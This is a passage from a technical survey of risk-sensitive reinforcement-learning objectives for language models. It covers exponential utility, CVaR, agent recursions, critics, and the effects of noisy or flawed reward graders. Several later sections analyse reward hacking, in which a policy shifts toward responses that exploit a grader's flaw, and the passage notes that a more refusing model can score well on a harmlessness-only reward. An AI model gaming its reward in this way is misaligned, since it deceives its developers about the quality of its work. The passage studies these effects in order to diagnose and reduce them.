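| Reviews | Worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Reviews | Worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Web text | Worst 20% | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.105 |
| Web text | Worst 80% | −0.086 | −0.094 | −0.083 |

The worst 80% is the closest measure here to an average. On reviews, training at α = 0.1 instead of 0.9 lowers the score on that measure by 0.10 and raises it on the worst 20% by 0.37. This trade-off is expected, but the standard deviations across five seeds are about 0.25, so the drop could be due to chance. The other two tasks show no drop on the worst 80%. Neither does Llama on the safety dataset, where the cautious model scores 8.59 against 5.68 on the worst 20% and 9.25 against 8.86 on the worst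 80%.

Using a negative η had no apparent downside on the safety dataset, but the reward there measures only harmlessness, so a model that refuses more often could score well while becoming less useful. Liu and colleagues used a second grader, Gemma 4, to check that their results did not depend on the original harm model, but it also scored the responses for safety. They acknowledge that human evaluation is still missing.

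Describing the desired α in the prompt did not work well. With such an instruction, the untrained Pythia-70M scored 0.98 on the worst 20% of the safety dataset, compared with 8.54 for the trained model. α is easier to discuss than η, but someone still has to decide how much caution is enough, and Liu and colleagues found no accepted procedure for choosing it. In other fields, people follow regulations or try several values, such as 0.1 to 0.01 in energy planning.

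### How much evidence there is for a negative η

There is little direct evidence on this choice. No published experiment appears to train the same language model separately with a negative η, CVaR and expected reward, and then compare the rare failures. Such a comparison is technically feasible, since *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) describes a general algorithm that covers both the exponential objective and CVaR.

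The most closely related paper is *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025). It modifies direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. The paper uses versions of both CVaR and the exponential measure, but applies them at each step of a response instead of once to the final reward.

In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) train a model to produce responses that beat an opponent's in pairwise comparisons. They replace the average chance of winning over the opponent's possible responses with a risk measure over those responses. Safety win rates improved, with no statistically significant drop in the overall preference win rate. This supports risk aversion in general, but it doesn't carry over directly to a reward with a rare severe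 failure, because the randomness here is in the opponent's response.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of harm costs relative to a reference policy, without using the exponential, and reports fewer safety problems with competitive helpfulness. Outside language models, *Risk-Entropic Flow Matching* (2025) applies the exponential formula to a generative model's training loss. This is equivalent to using a negative η on reward, except that the average is over a fixed dataset rather than the model's own outputs.

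Developers could also use a negative η to combine several reward models whose scores differ. Suppose five of them score a response 1, 1, 1, 1 and −3. The mean is 0.2, the minimum is −3, and the certainty equivalent C at η = −1 is −1.46. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested the minimum, which C approaches as η goes to negative infinity, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which approximates C near η = 0. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also used the minimum. These methods are similar to using a negative η, but they aren't tests of the exponential formula at a moderate value of η.

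### Risk over responses, prompts or bundles

Chaudhary and colleagues look for the worst responses across a batch of different prompts, while Liu and colleagues look for the worst responses to each prompt. This difference can matter more than whether the objective uses CVaR or the exponential. Suppose that every prompt has a 1% chance of a response with a harm score of 10. At η = −1, computing C for each prompt and then averaging gives −5.40. Now suppose that 1% of prompts always produce such a response and the others never do. Users suffer the same harm, but each prompt's reward is now certain, so the averaged form gives −0.10 at every η. Pooling all the responses before taking the logarithm gives −5.40 in both cases. A developer worried about a small set of disastrous prompts therefore needs the pooled form and harm scores that are comparable across prompts.

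The same ambiguity explains an apparent contradiction about reasoning. Jiang and colleagues report that risk-seeking training with RS-GRPO encourages exploration. Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) say in *RiskPO* that risk-averse training encourages exploration and that risk-seeking training makes a policy settle on a few answers too early.

RiskPO groups five questions into a bundle and adds up their right-or-wrong rewards, giving a score from 0 to 5. Its objective, mixed value at risk, gives extra weight to the lowest 20% of bundle scores, normal weight to the next 60%, and none to the top 20%. Ren and colleagues call this risk-averse because it emphasises low scores. They expect low-scoring bundles to contain hard questions, which RS-GRPO also emphasises, using a positive η.

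The earlier specialist (pass rates of 100% and 0% on two problems) and generalist (45% on both) show how the labels can agree.

| Random quantity | Measure | Specialist | Generalist | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of one response | Average C at η = 2 | 0.50 | 0.68 | Generalist |
| Reward of one response | Average C at η = −2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Specialist |
| Pass rate of a random problem | C at η = −2 | 0.28 | 0.45 | Generalist |
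| Total for two random problems | Chance of scoring 0 | 25% | 30% | Specialist |

A risk-seeking objective over responses and a risk-averse objective over pass rates both favour the generalist, so Jiang et al. and Ren et al. can use opposite terms for the same aim.

The last row, however, shows a problem for RiskPO. A bundle score depends on both the difficulty of the questions and the luck of individual responses. If the program picks questions independently at random, as in Ren and colleagues' formulation, the policy answers each one correctly with probability p̄, its average pass rate. The distribution of bundle scores then depends only on p̄, so the exact objective and its risk-seeking version both rank policies in the same order as expected reward. Any difference in results between the two versions must come from training, for example noise, clipping or the size of the updates.

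Ren and colleagues found that risk-averse training raised single-attempt accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 52% to 56% and kept the policy's entropy stable after an early fall. Risk-seeking training reached only 54%, and its entropy fell sharply. In the main comparison, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 46.7% on six harder benchmarks with their method, RiskPO, and 40.4% with GRPO. RiskPO also handles clipping and advantages differently, so the gap may not be due to risk aversion alone. Grouping questions into bundles seems important too. With one question per bundle, RiskPO averaged 65.8% on two easier benchmarks, below GRPO's 66.6%, but with five it averaged 68.3%.

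## Rewards and decisions spread over many steps

RiskPO sums rewards over questions that do not affect one another, whereas each step a language model takes as an agent changes what comes next. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the usual set-up. The model writes an output, such as a tool call, and the environment returns an observation, which joins the text the model reads before its next output. The same output can lead to different observations, because a search engine may be down or a user may change their mind. The total reward R of a trajectory is the sum of its step rewards.

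The gradient of C hardly changes. A trajectory's probability is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's, and only the policy's depend on the model's parameters. Therefore

∇C = E[(1/η)·(w − 1)·Σ_t ∇log π(a_t|h_t)], where w = exp(ηR)/E[exp(ηR)]

Here a_t is the output at step t and h_t is the history before it. A developer can sample a group of trajectories for one task, exponentiate each trajectory's total reward, and give every output in a trajectory the same advantage. But distinguishing the good steps in a trajectory from the bad ones requires a value at each step.

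### The multiplicative recursion

Let Z_t(s, a) be the average of exp(η × reward from step t onwards) when the agent takes action a in state s. The state contains everything that affects the future, which for a language model may be the whole history. Since exp(η(r + rest)) = exp(ηr)·exp(η·rest),

Z_t(s, a) = exp(η·r(s, a)) · Σ P(s′|s, a)·π(a′|s′)·Z_{t+1}(s′, a′)

where P(s′|s, a) is the environment's probability of moving to state s′, and the sum runs over next states and next actions. Ordinary values add the current reward to the future, whereas these multiply by its exponential. Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives the form in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026):

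Q_t(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1/η)·log Σ P(s′|s, a)·exp(η·V_{t+1}(s′))

V_t(s) = (1/η)·log Σ π(a|s)·exp(η·Q_t(s, a))

The Q equation takes a certainty equivalent over what the environment might do, and the V equation takes one over what the policy might do. V is zero after the last step, so a planner can compute Q and V backwards from there. The best policy picks the action with the highest Q at each state and step.

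It matters that the exponential applies to the total. Suppose two steps each earn 0 or 1 with equal probability. The rewards may always match, be independent, or always differ:

| The two rewards | Possible totals | C of the total, η = 2 | C of the total, η = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always match | 0 or 2 | 1.66 | 0.34 |
| Independent | 0, 1 or 2 | 1.43 | 0.57 |
| Always differ | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

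Computing C for each step's reward and adding the results gives 1.43 at η = 2 and 0.57 at η = −2 in every row. This sum is correct only when the steps are independent. For a cautious agent, it undervalues a fallback that works exactly when the first attempt fails. The recursion values the fallback correctly because V_{t+1} depends on the state that the first step produced.

### Why discounting makes η shrink

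Reinforcement learning often multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. This keeps the total finite in tasks that never end. Inside the exponential, however, a reward at step t now appears as ηγ^t·r_t, so its effective risk parameter is ηγ^t. The best value of a state therefore depends on η as well:

V(s; η) = max over a of { r(s, a) + (1/η)·log Σ P(s′|s, a)·exp(ηγ·V(s′; γη)) }

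At γ = 0.95, the effective η halves about every 14 steps, so an agent that starts out very cautious ends up nearly indifferent to risk.

Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, show the effect with a repeated two-step lottery for a prize of 7. In each lottery, the agent can pay 1 for an 80% chance of winning, play free with a 50% chance, or receive 1 and play with a 20% chance. With η = −1 and γ = 0.95, the best policy takes the 1 in the first four lotteries and pays in all later ones, for a score of 22.8. Paying every time, the best fixed policy, scores 21.4. The best choice changes even though the lotteries are identical, because the effective η has shrunk to −0.66 by the fifth.

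This plan is not time-consistent, because the agent would abandon it if it solved the problem again later. If it recalculated at the fifth lottery with η = −1, it would take the 1. However, Bäuerle and colleagues prove that with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy stops changing after a finite number of steps. If η is close enough to zero, a single fixed rule is optimal from the start.

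The alternative is to keep η the same at every step and discount the certainty equivalent instead:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + (γ/η)·log Σ P(s′|s, a)·exp(η·V(s′)) }

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) that a stationary policy, one that uses the same rule at every step, is optimal for this nested objective. However, V is no longer the certainty equivalent of the discounted total. In the lottery with η = −1, the nested objective favours taking the 1 every time, which scores only 15.6 on the original objective. Without discounting, the two objectives are the same.

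Theorists often choose the nested form because it has a stationary optimal policy, as in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) and *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*.

### Q-learning for exponential utility

In May 2026, Thoppe and colleagues turned an equation that Evan Porteus published in 1975 into learning algorithms for the risk-averse case. They define two operators, each of which takes a table with one entry per state and action and returns an updated table. For a negative η, the operator T is

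T(Q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + (γ/η)·log Σ P(s′|s, a)·exp(η·max Q(s′, a′))

and the operator F does the same job for the exponentials x = exp(ηQ/γ):

F(x)(s, a) = exp(η·r(s, a)/γ)·Σ P(s′|s, a)·[min x(s′, a′)]^γ

The maximum and minimum are over the next action a′. F uses a minimum because a better action has a smaller exponential when η is negative.

Both operators are contractions. Applying T to two tables multiplies the largest gap between their corresponding entries by at most γ, and F does the same to the largest gap between the logarithms of those entries. Each operator therefore has exactly one fixed point, a table it leaves unchanged, and applying the operator repeatedly approaches that table from any starting table.

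A learner does not know P and sees one next state at a time. In F, the average over next states is outermost, so a single transition gives an unbiased estimate, and the algorithm for F updates x directly. In T, the average is inside a logarithm, so the algorithm for T keeps a second table to track this average and updates that table faster than Q. Thoppe and colleagues prove that both algorithms converge with probability one, under conditions on sampling and step sizes. If the learner samples states and actions independently, the average error of the T algorithm after n updates can shrink almost as fast as 1/√n. They prove a rate for the F algorithm only in a version that uses a single number instead of a table.

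They also state that the fixed point of F equals the average exponential of the discounted total, and that the resulting policy is the best stationary one for that objective. This is false when γ is below 1, because F raises an average to the power γ instead of averaging the powers. Suppose γ = 0.5, the risk parameter on the discounted total is −1, and the only reward is 0 or 4 with equal probability, two steps from now. The discounted total is 0 or 1, so the average exponential is (1 + exp(−1))/2, or about 0.68. The fixed point is the square root of (1 + exp(−2))/2, or about 0.75.

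The difference can change the policy. In the lottery, with the same risk parameter of −1 on the discounted total, the policy given by the fixed point is to take the 1 every time, which scores 15.6. Paying every time is also a stationary policy, and it scores 21.4.

The fixed point is instead the nested value. The convergence proofs do not rely on the incorrect equation, so the algorithms still find the best policy for the nested objective. Considering only stationary policies does not lower the best achievable value of that objective. A developer who wants the certainty equivalent of the discounted total needs a different method.

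### A critic that works with logarithms

Tables are impractical for large problems, so a neural network has to estimate the values. In 2019, Nass and colleagues avoided using values by multiplying each trajectory's gradient by exp(η × total reward), but this can let a few trajectories dominate an update. Noorani and colleagues also used policy gradients in a 2022 paper, and later trained a critic, a network that predicts the value of an action. In their method, R-AC, the critic outputs the exponential value itself.

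Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, show why critics fail when they directly estimate the expected exponential of η times the total reward. At η = 1, a total reward of 100 requires an output of exp(100), which is too large for single precision. At η = −1, the same reward makes the output and its gradient almost zero. They trained such a critic on CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, with η at −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1, and only one of the four values led to an optimal policy.

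Their critic outputs q, the logarithm of the exponential value, so q/η estimates the certainty equivalent. The training loss still compares exponentials:

[exp(q) − exp(y)]², where y = ηr + q′

and q′ is the critic's output for the next step. Comparing q with y directly would be more stable, but it would train q towards the average of y, which is η times the ordinary expected reward. The attitude to risk would disappear.

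The loss gradient contains the factor exp(q)·(exp(q) − exp(y)). Granados and Pacheco rewrite it as exp(q + max(q, y)) times a number between −1 and 1, so only the exponential can overflow. They subtract a normalising constant based on the current batch from the exponent and clip the result. With these changes, the method learned optimal policies on CartPole at all four values of η. However, clipping can reduce the influence of extreme outcomes, which the objective is supposed to emphasise.

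The full algorithm, rsEAC, trains a deterministic policy. Its gradient uses the derivative of q/η with respect to the action, so it needs no exponential weights. The exact gradient averages over states under tilted dynamics, which make favorable or unfavorable transitions more likely depending on the sign of η. rsEAC instead uses states from stored experience, and Granados and Pacheco's proof that this approximation improves the policy covers only the tabular case. For long tasks, they also replace q′ with γq′ in the target. After exponentiation, the target has the same form as F, so the practical algorithm optimizes a nested objective, but the paper's theory covers the undiscounted total.

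In a 10 × 10 grid world with a cliff and occasional random moves, tabular agents with negative η took a longer route away from the cliff, while those with positive η walked along its edge. At η = −10, the value estimates exploded and the agent could not reach its goal.

The main tests used three simulated robots, Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant, and added noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of 7 or 10 to the reward in some regions. An agent maximising expected reward has no reason to avoid this noise, because it averages zero. Over ten random seeds, rsEAC learned to spend little time in the noisy regions and beat R-AC on every task. It roughly matched MVPI, which penalises the variance of rewards at each step, and did better on Ant, the most complex of the three. The evidence favours log-domain training over earlier exponential critics, but it does not clearly favour the exponential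 objective over a variance penalty. Granados and Pacheco also warn that their fixes may not stabilise every problem and that η still needs tuning for each task.

### Applying this to language-model agents

Neither Thoppe and colleagues nor Granados and Pacheco trained a language model, so the implications for agents come from the algebra rather than from experiments.

The simplest choice is to exponentiate each trajectory's undiscounted total reward once, which fits common practice. *EPO* (2025) trains agents on a final reward of 0 or 1, without discounting, and *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives every response in a trajectory the same advantage. A developer who wants shorter trajectories can subtract a penalty for each turn from the total instead of discounting.

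When the only reward is a final 0 or 1, η never changes which output is best at a given turn, even in a random environment. An output's certainty equivalent rises with p, the chance of eventual success after that output, at every η, just as it rises with the pass rate on a single prompt. η therefore affects only how much each task counts and how training proceeds. *TreeHCA* (2026) uses the same p as its value for an agent's decision, averaging over the observation that follows.

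Adding other rewards to accuracy can make the exponential objective prefer a different action from expected reward. *PI-Mem* (2026), for example, adds a bonus for finishing in fewer turns. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and an agent can either answer now, with a 60% chance of being right and a guaranteed bonus of 0.15, or search again, with an 80% chance of being right and no bonus. Searching has the higher expected reward, 0.80 against 0.75, but at η = 2 answering now has the higher certainty equivalent, 0.94 against 0.91. The developer has to add the bonus before exponentiating, or the objective will not be the certainty equivalent of the total reward. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) describes how a positive η can also make the agent plan as if the environment will respond favourably.

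Many developers want a separate signal for each turn. *TRACE* (2026) points out that a final reward cannot distinguish useful tool calls from redundant or harmful ones in the same trajectory, and *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) lists several methods that derive such signals from outcomes. Under the exponential objective, the correct weight for output a after history h is

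E[exp(ηR) | h, a] / E[exp(ηR)]

The weight is the average of exp(ηr) over possible continuations, not the exponential of the average reward. If half the continuations succeed, with reward 1 for success and 0 for failure, the weight at η = 2 is 4.2, while the exponential of the average reward is 2.7. A critic trained to predict expected reward therefore cannot be used to compute this weight when the outcome is uncertain.

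If η varies within a trajectory, the objective depends on when the agent learns the outcome, whereas with a constant η and no discounting, only the distribution of the total reward matters. For example, if η is 2 on the first turn and 0.5 on the second, a coin toss for a reward of 0 or 1 is worth 0.72 when the first turn settles it and 0.56 when the second does. A developer can still plan backwards with a fixed schedule for η, but the result is not a certainty equivalent of the total reward.

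Weighting each turn's update by its own η, without such a recursion, can make the agent's choices inconsistent across turns. Suppose the agent can give up 0.05 of reward on the first turn for access to the coin toss, and on the second turn choose between the toss and a sure 0.6. Without access, it gets the 0.6. With η = 2 on the first turn, access looks worthwhile, because the toss is valued at 0.72 and 0.72 − 0.05 is more than 0.6. But with η = 0.5 on the second turn, the agent prefers the sure 0.6, so it ends up with 0.55 instead of 0.6.

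StepRS-GRPO, which lowers η as each block of text fills in, has no such guarantee either. Yu and colleagues say their analysis does not show that its clipped update optimises an exact objective over trajectories. Their rewards are 0 or 1, which limits the harm because every η then favours a higher chance of success. With graded rewards or costs at intermediate steps, the preferred policy can depend on η.

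## How wrong or noisy rewards mislead the objective

The exponential objective treats random grader errors, which change only the score, the same way as random tool failures, which change what the agent achieves. When η is positive, the objective favours spread in the scores, even when it comes from the grader's mistakes.

### A bonus for noise

Suppose a grader adds Gaussian noise ε to the true reward, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and draws new noise each time it scores a response. If the noise is independent of the reward,

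E[exp(η(r + ε))] = E[exp(ηr)] · exp(η²σ²/2)

Taking the logarithm and dividing by η shows that the noise adds ησ²/2 to C. With σ = 0.5, this raises C by 0.25 at η = 2 and lowers it by 0.25 at η = −2. Expected reward stays the same because the noise has zero mean.

If every response gets equally noisy scores, the bonus is constant and doesn't change the ranking of policies. It can change the ranking when some responses get noisier scores than others. Suppose a language model used as a judge scores short factual answers consistently but scores rambling essays with σ = 0.5. At η = 2, an essay with a true reward of 0.5 counts as 0.75 and ranks above a factual answer with a reward of 0.7, so training moves the policy towards text that the judge can't score reliably. At η = −2, the same essay counts as 0.25 and ranks below a dull answer with a reward of 0.3, so a developer who chooses a negative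 η out of caution can lose good but unusual answers.

Keeping scores between 0 and 1 limits the damage, because Hoeffding's lemma then implies that C = (1/η) log E[exp(ηr)] exceeds the mean score by at most η/8. Grading each response k times and averaging the scores cuts the bonus from noise of variance σ² to ησ²/(2k). With four gradings, a bonus of 0.25 falls to about 0.06. The developer has to average the scores before exponentiating them, because averaging the exponentials keeps the whole bonus.

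With right-or-wrong scores, the average score determines the whole distribution, so there is no separate bonus for noise. A checker's mistakes still do harm, because the objective gives more weight to hard prompts, where accepted answers are less likely to be right. Suppose a checker accepts all right answers and 2% of wrong ones. On a prompt that the model solves half the time, 98% of the accepted answers are right. On one that it solves 1% of the time, only 34% are. Training at η = 2 gives the harder prompt 3.6 times the multiplier of the easier one. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) adjusts ordinary GRPO for noisy rewards. The same adjustment would not be enough here, because the exponential of an unbiased score is not an unbiased estimate of the exponential of the true reward.

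A negative η gives the most weight to the lowest rewards, so it amplifies the error when a grader scores a good response too low. Suppose one response in 1,000 is dangerous, and the grader flags every dangerous response along with 1% of safe ones. About 91% of the flagged responses are then safe, but each still gets the largest update in its group, which makes it less likely.

### When the average is infinite

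E[exp(ηr)] is infinite for some reward distributions. A distribution has a heavy upper tail if the probability of a reward above x shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every positive t, which makes E[exp(ηr)] infinite at every positive η. With lighter tails, it can still be infinite when η is large. For example, if rewards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, it is finite for η < 1 and infinite for η ≥ 1.

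A finite sample never reveals this, because it always returns a number. From N responses, the estimate of C lies between the largest reward minus log(N)/η and the largest reward itself. Suppose the probability of a reward above x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1, so that the average reward is 1.5. These are typical results at η = 2:

| Responses | Typical largest reward | Range for the estimate of C |
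|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.5 | 2.4 to 4.5 |
| 6,400 | 21 | 17 to 21 |
| 640,000 | 97 | 91 to 97 |

The estimate keeps growing with the sample and says little about a typical response.

The training update also looks normal. If the group's average includes the response itself, no advantage under C can exceed (N − 1)/η. Suppose a bug gives one response in a group of 64 a score of 100 and the rest earn about 0. The advantage of the misscored response is 31.5 under C at η = 2 and 98.4 under expected reward. A single extreme error can therefore do less damage to one update under C, although it erases nearly all the differences between the other responses' advantages.

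The best-known result on heavy-tailed reward errors is for expected reward with a KL penalty, not the exponential objective. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the score as the sum of true utility and an error. They prove that if the reference policy's scores have a heavy upper tail and a finite mean, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

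The construction very slightly raises the probability of extremely high scores. Under the distribution above, scores over 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion. Raising that to 1% increases the average score by about 15, with a divergence of 0.15. Scores over 100,000 are far rarer, but raising their probability to 0.01% increases the average by the same amount, with a divergence of only 0.0024. If those scores are errors and true utility has a light tail, users get almost the same quality as before.

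Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist but acknowledge that training may not find them. Their theorem does not cover the exponential objective, which fails even before training. If the score is heavy-tailed and η is positive, C is infinite for the reference policy, and a finite KL penalty cannot offset that. The best value of KL-penalised expected reward is infinite for the same reason, since it equals β·log E_ref[exp(r/β)].

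Real graders have some maximum score, but a rare bug can still dominate C. Suppose a policy earns 0 except for a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a bug that gives 100. Its expected reward is 0.0001, but at η = 2 its C is 93. A policy that always earns 1 without the bug has a C of 1.

Kwa and colleagues tested for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. On 16,000 responses written by a chat model, the larger model's scores looked roughly Gaussian, which is a light tail. The tail of its scores on 30,000 random token sequences was ambiguous. They also searched for text with extreme scores. A policy that produced their highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have had a divergence of about 13 and an average score only about 0.02 higher. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, though the search covered a tiny part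 of the possible text.

Bounded or light-tailed rewards are recommended. But if the true reward has a heavy tail, as trading profits do, clipping it removes the incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses. Similarly, in discovery tasks, capping the reward at the best known result would give a response that beats the record no more reward than one that ties it.

### Tilting towards an imperfect score

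A reward model usually gives the same text the same score every time, so its errors do not average out over repeated grading. An overrated response therefore stays overrated, which can mislead training on expected reward as well as on the exponential objective.

The proxy reward is the score used in training. If it is the true reward plus an independent error, and both are Gaussian across responses with variances s² and σ², tilting by η raises the average true reward by ηs² and the average error by ησ². In this Gaussian case, part of the gain in proxy reward is error, but the average true reward never falls. It does fall when errors are concentrated among the highest scores.

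Suppose half of a policy's responses are poor and earn 0 from both measures. Another 45% are good, with a proxy reward and a true reward of 0.8. The remaining 5% exploit a flaw in the grader, earning a proxy reward of 1 for work worth 0. Multiplying each probability by exp(η × proxy reward) and rescaling gives:

| η | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Share exploiting the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
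| 0 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 19% |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 35% |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 73% |

As η increases, the tilt at first mostly replaces poor responses with good ones, but later it replaces good ones with exploits. The average true reward changes with η at a rate equal to the covariance of the true and proxy rewards under the tilted distribution. It peaks near η = 3.7, where this covariance reaches zero.

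*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this condition to choose how far to tilt. It studies methods that sample n responses from an unchanged model and pick one. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring response, while soft best-of-n picks at random with probabilities proportional to an exponential of the score.

The first experiment used 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt and deliberately reversed the relationship between proxy and true reward at the top of the range. With only the top 5% mis-scored, the best tilt gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. A second, more realistic experiment used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. A reward model trained on human preferences provided the true reward, and small models trained on its judgements, some with 25% of the labels corrupted,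 served as proxies. Tuning the tilt kept true reward at its peak in cases where it rose and then fell as n grew, but no tilt was best when a proxy was always at odds with the true reward.

The average true reward can rise, fall and rise again as the tilt η grows, which contradicts a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues that it has at most one turning point. Take four responses with proxy rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, true rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1, and untilted probabilities proportional to 1, exp(−3), exp(−9) and exp(−18). The average true reward is 0.05 without a tilt, 0.69 at η = 4.5, 0.31 at η = 7.5 and 0.95 at η = 12. A developer choosing a tilt should therefore test a wide range of values rather than stop at the first decline.

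The more data a proxy is trained on, the further a policy can usefully be tilted towards it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, analyse a simplified model in which each response's true reward is an independent Gaussian draw. They show that the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and the KL divergence, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Divergence much beyond log M brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation.

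One test of how the true reward depends on M, the number of training comparisons, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. The proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The evaluation used 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, all from one fixed model. Under exponential tilting, a √(log M) curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best true reward. A plain logarithm fit almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, so the exact shape is uncertain. Returns diminish quickly with either curve, and going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%.

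Sampling more efficiently from the tilted distribution does not correct errors in the reward that defines it. Liu, Wan and Gündüz (2026), in *ExpBoN*, introduce a selection method that approaches this distribution with fewer samples than soft best-of-n, and they warn that reaching it faster may amplify over-optimisation. Their bound on the loss of true reward includes the range of true rewards multiplied by tanh(ηω/4), where ω is the gap between the grader's largest overestimate and largest underestimate. With true rewards between 0 and 1 and errors of up to 0.1 in either direction, this worst-case term is 0.10 at η = 2 and 0.38 at η = 8.

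### What carries over to training on C

Khalaf and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues, and Liu, Wan and Gündüz all tilt a fixed reference policy rather than train a policy on C. A single such tilt gives the best policy for KL-penalised expected reward. When a policy is trained on C, however, the tilts accumulate, so n exact rounds at η are equivalent to one tilt of nη. Four rounds at η = 2 would take the policy in the table to the row for η = 8, past the peak. A small η therefore does not make the final policy safe, and the developer still needs a KL penalty or a stopping rule.

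Training can also reach responses that the reference policy almost never produces, where nobody has checked the proxy. Experiments on a fixed pool of responses may understate that danger. The tilts that worked best in those experiments are also not recommended values of η for training, particularly since Khalaf and colleagues tilt by a response's rank rather than its raw score.

The preference for the very top scores does carry over. In the example, the exploit's advantage is 1.5 times the good response's under expected reward, 14 times under C at η = 8, and 1.2 times under C at η = −2. The exploit still has the larger advantage at η = −2, so a negative η does not protect against a response that the grader consistently overrates.

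The algebra also suggests a test that needs no extra training, which is to score a group of responses with a second, more trusted grader and compare the plain average of its scores with their average under the exponential weights. If the weighted average is lower, the update favours responses that the second grader scores lower. In the example, the plain average is 0.36. The weighted average is 0.52 at η = 8, so the first update would help, but 0.21 at η = 16, where even the first update would do harm. The test is exact only for small steps by a policy that can adjust each response's probability separately.

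### Diagnosing failures

| Failure | When to expect it | Warning sign | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response dominates the weights | Large η of either sign; scoring errors | Effective sample size near 1 in most groups | η closer to 0, bounded rewards, larger groups, an advantage cap |
| The policy exploits the grader | Mainly positive η, but possible at any η | Training reward rises while an independent grader's score does not | Regrade top responses, repair the grader, stop earlier, lower η |
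| Advantages vanish | Fixed η with narrowing rewards; very large η under C | Advantages near zero although rewards differ | Rescale η if the differences are real; for a very large η, lower it |
| Answers lose diversity | Long training on one problem, with or without a positive η | One family of solutions takes over | Stop earlier, add an exploration bonus, restart from varied solutions |
| Easy problems newly fail | Positive η | Pass rate falls on problems the earlier model solved reliably | Lower η |

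An advantage cap matters most with leave-one-out averages. It limits only the size of the push, so an overrated response still becomes more likely.

Regrading matters most when a developer keeps only the best result. If 25,600 equally fast programs were each timed once with 1% noise, the fastest measured time would be about 4% too low. Yuksekgonul and colleagues guarded against this by timing selected GPU programs ten times and reporting confidence intervals. On one task, they repeated the selection on three machines of the same type and found a different best program on each.

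Yuksekgonul and colleagues also gave zero reward to programs that failed correctness checks, and asked the competition's organisers to review the winning code for another task. The organisers noted that the code stored intermediate results at reduced precision. The rules allowed this, but it could cause numerical problems in full workloads. The reward measured only speed within the stated tolerances, so repeated timing would not have revealed this risk.

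When advantages vanish, the developer should compare the gap between different responses' scores with the spread from regrading the same response. If the gap is smaller, increasing η only amplifies noise. The KL-budget rule increases η automatically, even in this case.

The evidence on diversity is mixed. In tests by Riaz and colleagues, one family of solutions came to dominate under TTT-Discover. Jiang and colleagues found more distinct final answers after RS-GRPO than after GRPO in 1,024 samples per problem. Some of the extra answers are presumably wrong, so the count should be read alongside a pass@k score. Ordinary training also reduces diversity. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) reports that GRPO on code-generation tasks peaked at 55.0% after a single step and then declined, and that lower learning rates did not prevent this.

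An implementation mistake can also cause a collapse. Jiang and colleagues attribute the poor results of one pass@k method to advantages that are never negative, which made entropy fall quickly. A developer who forgets to subtract 1 from the exponential weights would also get advantages that are never negative.

A check for new failures on easy problems needs a threshold, because a drop from a perfect score may be due to chance. A problem with a true pass rate of 99.9% has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 1,024 attempts. A better check counts the problems whose pass rate falls by several points and compares that count with the same count from a run at η = 0.
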